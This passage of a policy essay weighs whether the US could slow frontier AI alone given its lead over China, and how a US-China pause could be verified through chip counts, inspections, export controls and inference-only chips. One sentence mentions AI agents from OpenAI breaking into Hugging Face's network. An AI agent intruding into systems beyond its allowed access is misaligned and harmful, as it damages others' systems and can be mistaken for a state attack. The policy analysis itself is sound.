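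In June, Anthropic conceded that a company pausing alone would mostly give the lead to those that continued, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. Many people in Washington fear that a country pausing alone would do the same. How serious that danger is depends on how far ahead the United States is.

### The size of the American lead

On 3 December, ChinaTalk compared the main estimates of how far Chinese AI models trail American ones. Epoch AI finds an average lag of about seven months behind the American frontier. But Epoch dates models by their public release, and American companies often keep their best models in-house for months, while Chinese companies seem to rush theirs out. ChinaTalk's writer therefore adds about two months to Epoch's figure. The AI Futures Project puts the gap at four to eight months. According to Freedom Bunker,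 Amodei wrote in November that it is rarely more than 6 to 12 months.

Chinese developers owe part of their position to American work. They can train on the outputs of American models (distillation), or wait a few months and buy the same training data more cheaply. They can also read published research, and spies can steal the rest. IFP estimates that the leading American companies have about 16 times as much computing power as the Chinese ones, which by itself should give a lead of about 13 months. It thinks distillation removes half of that lead. The conversion from computing power to months is imprecise, though. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (November 2025) equates a tenfold advantage with one to two years. At that rate, a 16-fold advantage would give a lead of 14 to 29 months.

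The lead limits how long the United States could slow down alone. If each country's pace is a fraction of its present speed, then

months until China draws level = lead ÷ (Chinese pace − American pace)

| American pace | Chinese pace | Lead of 4 months | Lead of 7 months | Lead of 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halted | Full | 4 | 7 | 12 |
| Halted | Half | 8 | 14 | 24 |
| Half | Full | 8 | 14 | 24 |
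| Half | Three-quarters | 16 | 28 | 48 |

The AI Futures Project thinks China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted completely. Given a US lead of four to eight months, that implies China would progress at a third to two-thirds of its present pace.

A government that wanted to stay ahead would have to restart training before the gap closed. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that GPT-6 Astra probably took four to six months to train. If a new run takes five months and the competitor continues at full speed, a country with a seven-month lead could halt for only about two months. A partial slowdown could last longer. Two of the 90-day waits in Amodei's proposed law would delay training by six months at most, and probably much less.

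### Slowing American companies first

The AI Futures Project would start with American companies and later turn the domestic rules into an international agreement if possible. It argues that this would slow China too, because Chinese developers would have weaker models to learn from and less worth stealing. China might also choose to regulate in the same way. If it didn't, the United States could speed up again when Chinese dominance seemed imminent.

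The argument about copying is weaker for a full halt than for a partial slowdown. A halt doesn't withdraw the models that American companies already sell, so Chinese developers could learn from those until they had nearly caught up and run out of things to copy. A halt may therefore do more to keep China from going far beyond the American frontier than to stop it from reaching that frontier. thezvi also thinks the American advantage is largest on the question of whether China would push the frontier much further by itself.

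If American companies kept each finished model private for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of new models to learn from, and ChinaTalk argues that the balance between the two countries might hardly change. By contrast, it expects limits on compute, or on the use of AI in research, to shrink the American lead but not eliminate it.

American companies are also making their models harder to copy. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that its new protections have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering a model's hidden reasoning has fallen from 54% to under 1%. But a coding agent's actions remain visible because it edits files and runs tests on the customer's own machine. Coding is also the skill that matters most for automating AI research. MiniMax's campaign, which focused on agentic coding, accounted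 for about 13 million of the 16 million exchanges in the Chinese distillation campaigns that Anthropic disclosed in February.

If these protections worked fully, the lead should grow towards 13 months, but an American slowdown would then do less to slow China. The two effects roughly cancel out during a halt, because a competitor seven months behind would take 14 months to catch up at half speed, while one 13 months behind would take 13 months at full speed.

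Theft could make these calculations irrelevant. The AI Futures Project warns that while American companies remain so easy to steal from, racing to superhuman AI might give it to China almost immediately. Slowing down while improving security could even leave the United States further ahead. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin thinks it entirely possible that the Chinese government is already stealing model weights, and suggests that Congress make companies fix this before they continue training more powerful models. Even people who care only about competition with China could support this condition.

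President Trump rejects slowing down. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* quotes him as saying that the United States is leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins". Leavy (2026) agrees in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*.

Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, doubts that any lead would satisfy such critics. When she asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States needed to be, nobody had a clear answer. She argues that they keep finding reasons, mostly poor ones, to think China is about to catch up. One is that China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips to turn that electricity into computing power. Another is that Chinese researchers are going home, but of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did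 in 2025.

Qian is right that "get ahead first" can justify delaying a slowdown forever if nobody specifies how large a lead is enough. The government could set that threshold before imposing a slowdown, for example by promising to relax the rules if the lead fell below five months. It would then need good estimates of how capable unreleased models are in both countries. American evaluators could assess the American models, but estimates for the other country would depend on intelligence gathering.

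### Export controls and talks

Amodei's November essay calls for coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls," and he welcomes the new incident hotline between the United States and China. He argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as they lead, so they should keep their lead as large as possible. He supports three bills on chip export controls, which thezvi lists as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

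Beijing called the September appeals for a slowdown "fearmongering" from a "Cold War playbook", TechRadar reports. The state-run Global Times described them as an attempt to hold back China's AI through "technological barriers and regulatory monopolies", as quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Both descriptions are unfair to the safety concerns, which Amodei has good evidence for. But he also says he wants China to stay behind, so it isn't surprising that Beijing sees the plan as a way to keep it there.

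Wiblin thinks stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position if the United States ever wanted a treaty. That works only if Washington would loosen the controls in return for something, such as inspections or limits on training. If China expects the controls to stay whatever it agrees to, it has no reason to agree. Washington would also lose its leverage if it loosened the controls without getting anything in return. Trump has suggested letting Nvidia sell its Blackwell chips to Chinese customers in two or three years, when newer chips have overtaken them, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*.

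### What the US–China dialogue covers

The United States and China held their first AI dialogue during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China's commerce ministry (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At their summit in Washington later that month, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). They also agreed on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). China called the dialogue an "important pathway" for advancing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US 'important pathway' for advancing AI*, 2026).

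The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that each side will be able to warn the other promptly about serious AI incidents. He also expects them to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) by Sputnik, a Russian state agency. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that he added that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences.

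The items on this list don't limit training, but they could make a later agreement easier. If agents from an American company broke into a Chinese network, as OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Beijing might mistake the intrusion for an attack by the US government. A quick warning could prevent that mistake. Exchanging test methods could also give the two sides a shared idea of what counts as safety evidence before they argue about how much is enough.

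Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer coordination on AI safety risks and said AI must always remain under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). At the Asia-Pacific leaders' meeting there, Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). The Chinese account also included a promise of more cooperation on AI, but neither side announced a major breakthrough, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option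 to contain chip row*.

Meanwhile the dispute over chips worsened. On 16 November the US Commerce Department began to restrict Chinese companies' access to American chips through data centres in other countries. HeadTopics reports that exporters now need licences to ship such chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, although companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met, and China threatened countermeasures. The leaders expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

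### Agreeing on a threshold and on proof

In one way, governments can agree more easily than companies can, because they are free to limit output together, while antitrust law may forbid rival companies from doing so. Each government can then bind every developer in its own country, and an agreement could start with only two governments.

But no regulator or court has authority over both governments to settle what "adequate safeguards" means. The governments would have to choose the judges as well as the standard, and the AI Futures Project expects choosing auditors to be harder than it would be for the US government alone. A ceiling on estimated risk would be difficult to share because it depends on trust in the people who make the estimates. Using perplexity as a shared measure would also be difficult because developers in both countries would have to trust whoever held the secret test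 text.

The same threshold would also affect the two countries differently. Suppose both agree that no developer may train beyond a certain level of capability without proving that its safeguards work, and that American companies reach this level in January and Chinese companies in August. If nobody has produced the proof by August, American companies will have lost their lead. China therefore has a reason to prefer a strict standard of proof at today's American frontier, while the United States has a reason to prefer a standard that also slows developers behind the frontier. A cap on the computing power used in each training run would cancel much of the American advantage in chips.

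Research proposals mostly base their limits on computing power, because both sides can measure it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would prevent every training run above a critical amount of computing power. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), sets more than one limit. Above one, an international authority would monitor the run, and the developer could use only approved training methods. Another would prohibit large amounts of further training on existing models. Neither scheme requires agreement on what makes a model safe, but for the same reason neither rewards a developer that can show its model is safe.

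### What inspectors could find out

*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes how to verify a pause between the United States and China. Each side declares its computing power, inspectors count the chips and audit the data centres, developers train only in audited clusters, and research becomes transparent. The table breaks this process into steps and adds some from other proposals.

| Step | What inspectors could learn | What they still would not know |
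|---|---|---|
| Compare chips with factory, sales and tax records | Roughly how much computing power a country has | What the chips are doing |
| Visit data centres | Whether enough chips are linked closely enough to train a large model | What happens between visits |
| Compare power use with declared chips | Whether a site runs many more chips than its owner declared | Whether the power goes to training or to serving customers |
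| Monitor the network between chips | Whether data moves as it does in training | How capable or safe the model is |
| Interview staff and read research records | The purpose of a run and the evidence for its safety | What staff do not know or are afraid to say |

The early steps are fairly reliable for very large runs. Fithian says training GPT-6 Astra probably took more than 100,000 chips. If each chip used 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling and networking, a site with 100,000 chips would draw 150 megawatts. An operator that had declared only 20,000 chips would have to explain why its site drew five times the expected 30 megawatts.

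A pause requires inspectors only to show that nobody is training. Conditional pacing also requires them to judge whether training runs are safe enough, which depends on the last step in the table, the one states find most difficult. A government can protect an employee who reports her company to its own regulator, but it may treat her as a spy if she tells a foreign inspector the same thing. Companies already hesitate to show METR their model architecture and training methods, and they would have to show these to a rival power's inspectors.

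Governments can check on each other with satellites and intelligence services, which companies cannot use, but governments can also hide much more than a company can. The AI Futures Project warns that a state might tamper with monitoring equipment or interfere with its supply chain, so software good enough to audit an American company would not be sufficient. It wants better hardware tools, such as network taps, ready in advance. Without them, each country might have to shut down most of its AI chips for a while, because neither could show what its chips were doing.

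Smaller runs would be the easiest to hide. If training efficiency tripled every year, a run that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 11,000 in two years. Inspectors who watched only for large pretraining runs would already miss most training. Qian cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that pretraining's share of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined compute fell from 67% in early 2024 to a projected 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training rose from about 5% to 55%. Much of reinforcement learning consists of running the model to produce attempts at a task, which looks much like serving customers. The draft treaty tries to catch smaller runs by covering any cluster with more computing power or memory than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Sixteen H100s would fit into two ordinary servers, so inspectors would have a very large number of sites to check.

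Remote computing creates a different gap. A Chinese company can rent chips in Malaysia, perhaps through a subsidiary, and a count of chips in China will not include them. The data centre's owner knows who pays the bill but may not know who controls the customer. A workable agreement would have to include the host countries and make cloud companies identify the real users of large clusters. The AI Futures Project calls computing power outside the monitored system "dark compute", and recommends acting now to keep the amount small.

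### Openly published models

Even an agreement on training that worked perfectly could fail to cover models that already exist. Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can copy them, train them further or remove their safeguards. *We need a hardware moratorium now* argues that removing the safeguards costs almost nothing compared with the original training, and that nobody knows how to make published weights resistant to such removal.

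This weakens any conditions that only one country imposes. Suppose an American regulator refuses to let a company release a model because it could help someone attack power grids. If Chinese developers are seven months behind and one of them publishes the weights of a similar model, everybody will have access to the same ability about seven months later. The American rule would give grid operators time to repair their systems, but it would not stop the ability from spreading.

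Published models also give developers outside an agreement a better starting point. A developer could take a model that was below the threshold when its weights were released and push it above with reinforcement learning. The draft treaty's limit on further training is meant for such cases, but enforcing it requires detecting much smaller training runs. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) adds that if dangerous systems already exist, authorities would have to control inference (running finished models), because limits on training would come too late.

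The United States and China could require a separate decision before a developer publishes a model's weights, and stronger evidence than for internal use, because nobody can reverse publication. Neither country would need to inspect the other's laboratories to detect a violation, since the weights would be on the internet. China would be giving up more than the United States if open-weight models are one of its strengths, as Qian says many Americans believe.

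### Responding to a breach

If a regulator catches an American company training without permission, it can fine the company or order it to stop while other companies keep obeying the law. A government has blunter tools against another government. It can cut off chips or raw materials, or resume its own training, which ends the agreement. These threats are larger than those a private company could make, but the government needs to be sure of the violation, because a mistaken accusation could restart the race both sides wanted to avoid.

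It also needs time. *Agreements Have a Clock* argues that a voluntary agreement holds only while each country can still answer a secret advance by the other, and that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause, even if nobody cheats, because both countries keep acquiring chips. Suppose a cheater would need 24 months to build a decisive lead with today's chips, and the other side needs ten months to notice and catch up. If each country's stock of chips doubles every year and training speeds up in proportion, the 24 months become 12 after one year and 6 after two. The agreement would stop deterring cheating during its second year, once a cheater needs less than ten months.

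*AI breakout time: a mechanism for an enforceable AI pause* proposes designing limits around this interval, as the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran did. That agreement kept Iran about a year away from having enough material for a bomb, so that other countries would have time to react. The article argues that the deal later broke down for political reasons largely unrelated to this part of its design. That is a fair defence of the mechanism, but it also shows that inspectors who can reveal secret cheating still cannot stop a government from leaving openly when its politics change.

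Governments could impose smaller penalties before fully returning to racing. If one side's power use rose without explanation, for example, the other could demand an immediate inspection. If its inspectors were turned away, it could suspend chip deliveries and keep its own developers ready to restart. Staying ready is easier under conditional pacing than during a long pause, because developers keep their teams and some of their training going. But a breach is also harder to prove, because the accused government can say it judged its developer's evidence sufficient.

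### The hardwired pause

In October 2026, more than two dozen researchers at Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and other institutions proposed an agreement that would avoid most questions of judgment. Their "hardwired pause" would stop the training of new frontier models for perhaps ten years by ending production of chips that can train them. Factories would instead make inference-only chips, which can run existing models but are not practical for training.

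Three of the researchers describe the plan in Mint. Some of the new chips could have an approved model's design and weights built into the circuits. Governments would phase out older chips once enough new ones were available. Until then, the older chips would stay in use, and inspectors would register them and check that nobody was training with them. Internationally governed "scientific preserves" could keep some training chips for declared, transparent research.

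The plan depends on only a few companies being able to make the necessary equipment. Only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it relies on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss. A handful of governments could therefore control the supply of new chips. China has tried hard to build a complete supply chain of its own, but Fithian says China is still not close to having one. He also says that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI, so a secret Chinese programme would struggle to advance the frontier.

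The researchers assume that the United States and China both want to pause, provided each can confirm that the other is doing so, but not that they trust each other. Wesley Holliday, a Berkeley philosopher and co-author, told Nautilus that political will may be the hardest part. The plan also needs a nearly complete count of existing chips and strict monitoring of chip factories. Because no new models could replace today's, governments would have to keep developers from exploiting a monopoly.

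*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates the feasibility of inference-only chips as medium and estimates that they are one to four years away. Some chips now sold for inference could probably be used for training with little extra effort, so manufacturers would have to design new ones to be bad at training. Until those chips are available, the pause would depend on the same inspections as any other agreement, and Fithian acknowledges that the inspection tools will take time to become reliable.

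More efficient training would slowly weaken the pause by reducing the number of chips a cheater needs. The researchers say a cheater would now need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond today's frontier. If the number were 300,000 and efficiency rose by 50% each year, about 5,200 chips would be enough after ten years. If efficiency tripled each year, about five would be enough. Tripling is unlikely to continue during a pause, because few chips would be available for experiments, but the range shows why the researchers make the length of the pause depend on these gains.

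Inference-only chips would also leave open some routes to greater capability, such as letting an approved model reason for longer or giving it better tools. If a model built into a chip turned out to have a dangerous fault, the developer could not train the fault away and would have to add safeguards outside the model or replace the chips.

Unlike conditional pacing, the hardwired pause stops even the most careful developer. But inspectors can verify it by counting chips and watching factories, so no government has to accept another's opinion of a safety case. Leaving the agreement would also be slow once the old chips were gone, because a country would first have to manufacture new ones. That delay addresses the shrinking response time that *Agreements Have a Clock* describes, but it would also hold up a restart that both countries had decided was safe.

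The scientific preserves could combine the two approaches. An international body might admit a training run to a preserve only after the developer had produced an adequate safety case. The United States and China would still have to agree on what was adequate, but their inspectors would have a few known sites to watch. A dispute over a safety case would delay one run without ending the agreement.
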